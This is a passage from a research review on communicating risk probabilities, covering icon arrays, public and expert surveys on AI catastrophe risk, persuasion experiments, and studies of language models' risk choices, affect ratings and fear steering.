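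Researchers have measured worry for some formats but not others, and it does not always change with perceived probability. Replacing a number with red icons for only the affected people makes the harm seem more likely, presumably because the unaffected people are no longer shown, but it did not increase worry. Adding a full icon array to a count has little effect on perceived probability or worry. A doctor may therefore be able to use an array to explain a risk without alarming the patient, but it seems unlikely to correct a fear that is already too strong.

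More elaborate graphics have not clearly done better. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) covers simulations, displays of randomness and other such graphics.

### People in charts

Designers of charts about wars and famines also give each person a separate mark, but they do it to arouse feeling. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, note that earlier studies found this had at most a very small effect on people's willingness to help. They tested a more direct approach with videos about hunger in Somalia. Some viewers saw charts, some saw photographs and stories of individuals, and some saw both. All could donate money.

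The stories alone raised the most, followed by the charts alone, and the combination raised the least. Small and colleagues had also found that adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations, though later studies cast doubt on how much more people give to a named child. Lee-Robbins and Adar tested only one way of combining charts with stories, but their result is evidence against the common assumption that the combination necessarily has the advantages of both.

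In *From Statistics to Individuals*, Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to let users move between statistics and individual victims. Users begin with a bar chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France in 2022. As they zoom in, the bars break up into squares, one for each victim, and the squares become life-sized figures that users can walk among. Interviews and observations suggested that this could deepen understanding and emotional engagement. The study did not measure responses to different numbers of victims, so it cannot show whether a larger death toll would produce a stronger response.

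*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* describes experiments on whether one patient's story sways people who have also seen the results of a clinical trial. In one version, the researchers added an icon array and showed that the patient in the anecdote was one of the people in the trial, so the story added nothing to the count of good and bad outcomes. Overall, anecdotes still influenced decisions when people had statistics or a decision aid.

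### Very small and very uncertain risks

An icon array for a risk of one in a million needs a million icons. If each icon were a square 5 millimetres wide, the array would measure 5 metres by 5 metres, with a single red square. In 1994, Weinstein, Hallman and Sandman (who developed the outrage model) tried something similar with sheets of printed dots. According to Ancker and colleagues, the dots did not change how likely people thought the harm was, compared with a number alone.

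A risk ladder saves space by placing risks one above another, often with familiar dangers for comparison. Many ladders and number lines use a logarithmic scale, on which each step represents a tenfold increase. The table shows where some probabilities would fall on a one-metre line with an ordinary scale starting at zero and with a logarithmic scale starting at one in a million.

| Probability | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
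|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 mm | 0 cm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 mm | 33 cm |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 mm | 50 cm |
| 1 in 100 | 1 cm | 67 cm |
| 1 in 10 | 10 cm | 83 cm |
| Certain | 100 cm | 100 cm |

The ordinary scale shows the sizes correctly, but nobody could see the difference between the smallest risks on it. The logarithmic scale makes that difference visible but puts a risk of 1 in 1,000 halfway to certainty. In all five findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people thought a risk was larger when they saw it on a logarithmic line with other dangers than when they read it as "1 in X", and they were more concerned wherever researchers measured concern. Either the line or the comparison with other dangers could be the cause. Comparisons without a line usually made no difference, which suggests that the line is the cause, but one experiment found that comparisons had the same effect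 whether they were given as numbers or shown on a line.

The time period also matters. Saying that a harm would occur once every 3,500 years made it seem less threatening, but a shorter interval had no such effect. Small risks can add up with repeated exposure, so an activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of infection each day carries a 31% chance over a year of daily exposure (1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31). In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues studied charts of accumulating COVID-19 risk and found that presenting the data as a narrative lessened a drop in people's concern, which is an improvement only if people were too calm to begin with.

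Verbal labels can help people interpret a small probability, but the communicator's choice of label then determines much of how they feel about it. Weak evidence suggests that labels such as "low" and "moderate" help people tell two probabilities apart. Labels can also make a risk seem larger than it is. The European Commission defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, but people who read the word generally expect a higher chance than people who read the numbers. If experts disagree about whether a risk is low, a communicator who labels it "low" sides with some of them.

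Giving a range is more honest when the probability is uncertain, but its effects are hard to predict. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 12 findings that compared single estimates with uncertain ones. In five, showing the uncertainty made the harm seem more likely or more worrying, and in the others it made no difference. One study found that a wide range made the harm seem more likely and the information less credible, while a narrow range did neither. Communicators might therefore be tempted to narrow an honest range to keep people's trust, especially with AI, where experts' estimates of catastrophe differ far more than most medical estimates do.

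### Whether worry follows probability

Many of these experiments tested only one probability, so they could show whether a format raised or lowered worry, but not whether it made worry more proportionate to the risk. The made-up ratings below, from 0 to 10, show the difference.

| Format | Worry about a 1 in 1,000 risk | Worry about a 1 in 10 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 7 | 8 |
| Icon array | 4 | 5 |
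| Ideal format | 2 | 8 |

The icon array makes people calmer about both risks, but no better at telling them apart. Researchers who tested only the 1 in 1,000 risk might consider the array a success. The ideal format would reduce worry about the small risk without changing worry about the large one. Ancker and colleagues point out that there is no "gold standard" for how strongly people should feel about a given probability, but researchers can still check whether people worry more about a larger one.

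Only 14 of the 466 findings in the second part of the review concerned people's ability to respond differently to different probabilities, and Ancker and colleagues rated all of that evidence weak or insufficient. They found no experiments on whether switching between percentages and counts helps people do this. Their review covers single probabilities, and warnings often give only one. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies in which people compared probabilities, such as the chance of illness with and without a treatment.

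A few of the 14 findings are encouraging. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to reduce risks of different sizes. Their answers reflected the differences better when the numbers came with a very large icon array than with a risk ladder. The studies of road injuries and arsenic found weak responses to such differences, so a picture may help people put a more sensible price on safety. But two other experiments found no advantage for pictures over numbers. Numeracy also mattered, but inconsistently. Comparisons with other dangers helped only less numerate people, while a logarithmic line showing the population's average risk helped only more numerate people.

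*Too Worried to Judge* examined frightening medical scenarios, where the affect gap might make people pay less attention to probability. Participants rated how likely the outcome was. Those who saw icon arrays gave different ratings for chances of 20% and 33%, but those who saw counts rated the two about the same. The icons also had a stronger emotional impact, but the likelihood ratings do not show that fear became more proportionate.

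Studies of real patients come closer. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making* combined two randomised trials of online tools that gave women breast cancer information tailored to their risk. Women who used the tools reported slightly more worry than those who received usual care or saw another website, by an average of 0.31 points. This could be good or bad, depending on which women became more worried. In a separate study, women worried more often after learning their predicted risk, and those at higher risk worried more. Fitting fear would follow this pattern, but the study had no comparison group, and women with a family history of breast cancer may have been more worried to begin with.

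Doctors could run a trial with patients whose real risks differ, since they cannot give patients false probabilities for an experiment. They would randomly assign each patient to see their own risk as a percentage or as an icon array, and measure worry before and afterwards. If worry rose more steeply with risk among patients who saw the array, that would be good evidence that a format can make fear fit the risk better.

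## Surveys and message experiments on fear of AI

Nobody knows how large the worst risks from AI are, whereas doctors who test an icon array usually know the size of the risk it shows. Most researchers who study fear of AI have asked people how risky AI seems, and fewer have tested whether a message changes people's answers.

### Ratings of 71 possible futures

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the method of the hazard surveys to AI. They recruited 1,100 people from a panel that resembled the population of Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as improve people's health, drive cars or destroy humanity. They rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it was good or bad overall. The researchers converted the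 ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

The average risk rating was 35 and the average overall rating was −20, so people generally disliked the futures they read about. Statements that seemed riskier tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variance in the overall ratings. Perceived likelihood had no significant correlation with perceived risk (0.15).

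That last result is weak evidence of probability neglect, although it fits the pattern. Many of the statements describe good outcomes, such as better health, which people have no reason to fear more when they are more likely. With only 71 statements, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Some people may also have taken the question about risk to mean "how bad would this be if it happened?", in which case likelihood would be irrelevant to their answer.

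The risk ratings, however, suggest that people did not judge by severity alone. They gave their highest rating, 68, to criminals misusing AI, and rated the worst outcome, the destruction of humanity, at 42. They may have rated it lower because it seemed unlikely or because they could not picture it.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared these answers with those of 119 academics who work on AI. The table shows some of the average ratings.

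| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| knows everything about me | 44 | 35 | 61 | 74 |

The two groups differed widely on how likely AI was to destroy humanity or escape control, but only slightly on jobs and surveillance. The experts thought the destruction of humanity extremely unlikely but still rated its risk above the neutral point, so they too seem to have given some weight to severity. These comparisons are rough because the researchers emailed about 450 people and asked them to pass the survey on, most of the experts who replied were in Germany, and only about 25 experts judged each statement.

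Across all the statements, experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64 across individuals, compared with −0.30 among experts. The affect heuristic could explain this, and so could the wish for consistent opinions that Brauner and colleagues suggest.

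### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

When pollsters ask about AI's harms separately, they find widespread concern about nearly all of them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that it could stir up political chaos. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60% in various polls.

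The percentages are all fairly close, even though the harms differ enormously in size. This may reflect the questions more than people's fear. A poll that counts everyone who is "concerned" treats a slightly uneasy person the same as one who cannot sleep. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to name important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The polls also used different wordings, so a gap of a few points between concern about jobs and concern about loss of control means little.

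Some of the concern may not be about AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group was "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), and another 29.1% were in "Extreme Alarm". People who were more concerned about AI also saw dangerous driving as a more serious problem where they lived. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to cultural worldviews, but the same pattern could come from a habit of choosing the strongest answer on every question, or from an anxious temperament. Brauner and colleagues cite a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both Germany and China.

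### How far apart the estimates are

To judge whether 29% of Americans are too alarmed, a reader would need to know the probability of the harms they fear. The most recent large set of estimates comes from a panel of 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up the panel to collect regular forecasts, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years.

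The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI advances. The median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%. Two people who disagree only about the speed of progress could therefore reasonably differ fivefold in their estimates of the danger this century.

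The public is sometimes less pessimistic than experts. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of past forecasts) at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. The German public, by contrast, thought the destruction of humanity was much more likely than experts did. Together, the two results suggest that the public's estimates may vary too little between moderate and extreme disasters, though the surveys covered different people in different countries.

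The best-known estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who received this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

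The gap between those two figures shows how much the researchers disagreed. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%:

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4

Two similar questions also had median answers of 5% or 10%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

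Only 15% of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts survey took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* draws attention to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that researchers who had given the subject little thought also gave a median estimate of 5%. A rival survey of similar size had a response rate of 4%.

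This reply makes it very unlikely that a few activists produced the result, but the 85% who didn't answer could be calmer or more worried than those who did. A median of 5% among those who answered means that roughly 7.5% of everyone invited put the risk at 5% or more. AI Impacts also discusses the concern that people with little practice at forecasting may write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%, a five-hundredfold difference.

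The word "catastrophe" adds to the confusion because it covers losses of very different sizes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than losing a tenth of humanity. These estimates are therefore not directly comparable to the expert panel's 0.08% to 1%, though they sound far more alarming.

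Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI answered the same question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The table compares these figures with others, including three personal estimates reported in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

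| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, median | More than 10% of people die | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, median | More than 10% of people die | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
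| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |

The individual estimates became news because they were high, so they do not show what a typical researcher believes. Someone who asks a chatbot will get little sense of how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 90% of the estimates from 241 models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

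### Whether warnings of extinction change minds

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same.

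The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines about catastrophe reduced concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after the same adjustment. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. People who had read about catastrophe still rated it as less likely than present harms.

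This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry, at least over the few minutes an online survey takes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with ten staff, for example, cannot work on every issue at once, even if voters worry about all of them.

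The experiments provide less evidence about fear. The capability question covered how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that it mixed likelihood with impact. They added separate questions about each, but a person can think extinction more likely without feeling more afraid. In the second experiment, they also asked about feelings towards AI and support for AI policies. The published analysis concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact, so it does not settle whether the headlines changed what people wanted governments to do.

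Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people thought would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction did worst overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

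Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method cannot support such a strong conclusion. People had to rank messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six worked. The study had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later signed a petition. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline about extinction may make people somewhat more concerned and still be a less effective call to action than a message about losing their jobs.

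### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after it.

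Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Because these figures are the midpoints of the ranges 40–60% and 60–80%, the change looks larger than it was. The median of 89 answers is the 45th, so if 44 people had already chosen a range above 60%, one more person doing so would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

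Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten experts are too few for a firm conclusion.

The evening very probably changed these people's answers. Other events can often explain a before-and-after difference, but little else could have happened to them in an hour. The reason for the change is less clear. Some may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares co-authored the study, which gave him an interest in the result. A comparison group that heard a different talk would have helped separate these explanations, and a second survey some months later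 would have shown whether the change lasted.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title may be easier to persuade than most, or harder if they already know the arguments. About half of the attendees are missing from the matched results, and they may have been less convinced than the rest.

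The study does not show that the audience's views became more accurate, since nobody knows the right answer. It also did not measure fear, so it cannot test whether fear follows probability. If it does, the 29 people who raised their estimates should have left more frightened than they arrived, and the 54 who did not change theirs should have been about as frightened as before.

### Varying the stated probability

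None of these experiments gave people different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and compared how afraid they were, and no published study appears to have done so. The gap is not very surprising. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, found that only 12.4% used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most warnings of extinction are about.

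Researchers could run such a test without inventing any figures, because real estimates differ so much. They could tell some people that a group of forecasters and specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and tell others that such a group put it at 20%. They would also have to ask people what chance they now believed, and the made-up results below show why. Afterwards they would explain the full range of opinion to everyone.

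| Possible result | Believed chance after reading 0.12% | Believed chance after reading 20% | Fear after reading 0.12% (0–10) | Fear after reading 20% (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reject the figures | 10% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| People accept the figures but neglect probability | 0.2% | 18% | 6 | 6 |
| Fear follows probability | 0.2% | 18% | 2 | 7 |

Someone who measured only fear could not tell the first result from the second.

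Two more groups could read the same two percentages, but for the chance of a large financial loss caused by AI. This would help show whether any probability neglect came from dread of extinction or from a general difficulty with percentages.

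## Tests of language models

People ask chatbots for advice about their careers, money and health, and use them to help write articles and leaflets about dangers. The trading platform Robinhood also lets customers authorise AI agents to trade on their behalf. The language models behind these tools learned from vast amounts of human writing, including people's accounts of what frightened them. A model that learned probability neglect from this writing could pass it on to many readers.

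Researchers have asked whether language models make the same errors as people, whether emotional wording changes their answers, and whether they have anything like feelings. These questions can have different answers. For example, a model might overreact to a vivid danger without feeling anything, because people who write about vivid dangers overreact.

### Choices between gambles

One simple test is to offer a model a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues published such a test in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026). They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba that can write out its reasoning before it answers. A typical choice would be between a guaranteed $20 and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average (0.40 × $55).

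When the prompt contained no emotion and the model could reason, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. Tak and colleagues fitted Prelec's weighting function to its choices and found an almost straight curve, which means the model weighted probabilities at roughly their stated values. With reasoning switched off, several models' choices hardly changed as the gamble became better or worse.

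However, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with the same prize and an unknown chance. Most of the other models that Tak and colleagues tested did the same, much more consistently than people usually do. This preference could affect a model's advice about dangers whose probabilities are disputed.

Newer models seem to rely more on expected value. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a certain amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49. Because the certain offers rose in whole tokens, a model that maximised expected value would score about 9.49. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its answers varied more with the wording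 of the question and what was at stake.

Earlier models showed a different trend. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the more advanced ones made more human-like errors on questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, the more advanced models did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right.

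Some behaviour can become more human across one company's successive models while other behaviour becomes less so, which makes a finding about one model a poor guide to its successor. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as the people did, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled less. But GPT-4.1 gave losses less weight than the people did, and all four models reported being happier than the people did.

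What a choice is about also affects how much risk models take. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave models three options with equal expected value but different degrees of risk. In a story about a tied championship game, they chose the safest tactic 88.8% of the time. When the team was losing, they chose the riskiest one 85.6% of the time. People also tend to take more risks when they feel they are losing, but in a story about changing careers the models did the reverse. When Payne gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 only the mathematics, the effect disappeared. A model that handles bare numbers well may still be swayed when someone describes a real situation.

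### Ratings of how an outcome would feel

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (October 2026) came closer to studying affect. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how they would feel about gambling outcomes. The models rated gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

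For gains, the fitted formula has this form:

rating = β × amount^ρ

The formula for losses is similar but gives a negative rating. The exponent ρ works like b in the formula for scope insensitivity, so ratings grow in proportion to the amount of money when ρ is 1 and barely grow when it is close to 0. The table shows what different values of ρ mean for gains of £1 and £10.

| Value of ρ | Where it comes from | Rating of £10 relative to £1 |
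|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Upper estimate for GPT-4o-mini, each outcome alone | 1.1 times |
| 0.20 | Roughly GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, each outcome alone | 1.6 times |
| 0.88 | Standard estimate from human choices | 7.6 times |
| 0.98 | GPT-5-nano, all outcomes together | 9.5 times |

When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, their ratings leveled off much more as the amounts grew than the standard human estimate would predict. Even a small win often got close to the highest rating. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in a single list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. When they could see only their own earlier ratings, the results were in between. Comparison also makes people more sensitive to quantity.

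Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −25, whereas people doing the same task had rated the two about equally strongly. If models relied on such ratings when giving financial advice, they might make losses sound too mild.

There is little sign that the models' reported feelings affect their choices. When the same models chose between gambles and certain sums, the bias towards gains largely disappeared, and most of them followed expected value fairly closely. Marks and Vollberg tried to predict the choices from each model's own ratings. This generally worked no better than predicting them from the money alone. The ratings did better in one case, but the advantage vanished once Marks and Vollberg allowed for differences between repeated runs of the model. The ratings may show only how a model answers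 questions about feelings.

### The missing test of probability neglect

The flattened ratings look like scope insensitivity but cannot show probability neglect, because every gamble in the study by Marks and Vollberg was 50:50. The other studies of gambles have much the same limitation.

| Study | Date | Models | Chances of winning in the gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | August 2025 | GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% or 50% |
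| Tak and colleagues, risk-taking task | January 2026 | Mainly Qwen3-4B | 30–70% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Marks and Vollberg | October 2026 | Ten, including GPT-5.2 | 50% |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | November 2026 | Nine, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 50% |

None of these gambles resembles a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues say that researchers still need to study very unlikely but extreme outcomes, which matter most for safety.

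In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured whether models act more cautiously when they perceive more danger. In July 2026 they had six models fly a simulated drone, sort patients by urgency and invest money. Each model rated how risky the situation was before choosing what to do. The models generally acted more cautiously when they rated the risk higher. Five of the six also kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. But the risk ratings, like those in the hazard surveys, may partly reflect severity, so a model that ignored probability could still act more cautiously when it rated the risk higher.

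Searches found no study that tested language models with Finucane and colleagues' texts about nuclear power or Rottenstreich and Hsee's questions about kisses and electric shocks. Researchers could easily adapt the shock experiment by asking each question in a new conversation. They would also need new outcomes, because descriptions of the original experiment may be in the models' training data. Payne wrote new scenarios for this reason.

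A better test for risk communication would have models write warnings about the same side effect at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and at a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. If both warnings frightened readers equally, either the warnings did not convey the difference in probability or the readers ignored it. Testing plain numerical warnings as well would help to show which.

Models can also mislead readers about probability through their choice of words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026) reports that models generally rank probability words in the same order as people but attach different numbers to them. For hedging words, the models' numbers tend to be higher. If a model writes "unlikely" to mean 30% and the reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the danger. Stating the number would avoid this misunderstanding.

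### Named children and statistics

In March and April 2026, Raiyan tested the identifiable victim effect in models more directly, giving 16 models a hypothetical $5 and asking how much to donate after they read either one child's story or statistics about many people in need. Across all the models, the average donation was $4.06 after the child's story and $3.79 after the statistics (d = 0.22), but results differed greatly between models.

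| Model | One child | Statistics | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, after instruction training | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, before instruction training | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan points out that the pooled effect is about twice the average in the human meta-analysis. Since large replications with people have found almost no effect, some models may show a bias that people barely have. They could have learned it from charity appeals, which often feature one child, or from psychology papers that describe the effect as well established. An average over 16 models also depends on which 16 a researcher picks, so it is weak evidence of what any particular chatbot will do.

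Results from the two versions of Llama 3 70B suggest that instruction training, which teaches a model to be a helpful assistant, can strengthen the effect. This evidence is limited, and results from the smaller Llama 3 8B could not confirm it, because that model gave $5 every time after the training and often failed to answer in the required form before it.

Larger numbers of victims did not increase donations. The models gave an average of $3.29 for one victim and $2.38 for three million. In the formula for scope insensitivity, b is therefore about −0.02, which means donations shrank very slowly as the number of victims grew. The $5 budget prevented donations from growing in proportion to the number of victims, but it doesn't explain why they fell. When the story was detailed, the models gave almost the same amount to one child ($3.60) as to a group of eight ($3.59).

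The models could define the identifiable victim effect correctly about 94% of the time, but still showed it. When Raiyan explained the effect to them before the appeal, they gave 18 cents less in response to the statistics and no less to the named child. Raiyan describes this as a close match to the experiment by Small and colleagues, but in that experiment the explanation reduced donations to the named child instead.

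### Two ways of making a model act afraid

The gambles described so far had neutral wording. Tak and colleagues used two kinds of emotion steering to test the effects of fear. In the first, they prompted the model to pretend to feel afraid and described what fear was like, such as expecting the worst. In the second, they left the prompt as it was and changed the numbers inside the model as it ran.

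A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. Tak and colleagues compared these lists for fearful and neutral texts and found a direction in which they differed. They then added some of that direction to the list at chosen layers:

new list = old list + β × fear direction

The fear direction has a length of 1, so β sets the strength of the push. For Qwen3-4B, they usually set β to 35.

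The two methods had quite different effects. With the fear prompt, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. It also turned down every coin flip that could lose money, including one that would win $14 or lose $5, an average gain of $4.50. When the researchers refitted the weighting function, even a high chance of winning received very little weight. Milder wording did not reliably weaken the effect.

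Altering the model's internal numbers made it more cautious, and the effect grew fairly smoothly with β. The model took fewer gambles than before but still accepted more of them as they became more valuable. The effects were smaller and less reliable than those from prompts. Not every model fit this pattern, and for Olmo3-7B, prompts sometimes gave the clearer results.

The written reasoning suggests why the methods differed. Given a fear prompt, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, calmly wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. After a strong internal push, it wrote "I'm shaking", denied it, and repeatedly lost track of the question. Confusion, rather than anything resembling fear, may have caused some of the change in its answers.

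The model was following an instruction to act afraid when it refused every gamble regardless of the odds. Its refusals resemble probability neglect, but they show how it portrays frightened people. The gambles in the weighting test offered only gains, so the model's low weights reflect pessimism about winning. Someone who neglects the probability of a plane crash instead gives too much weight to a tiny chance of harm.

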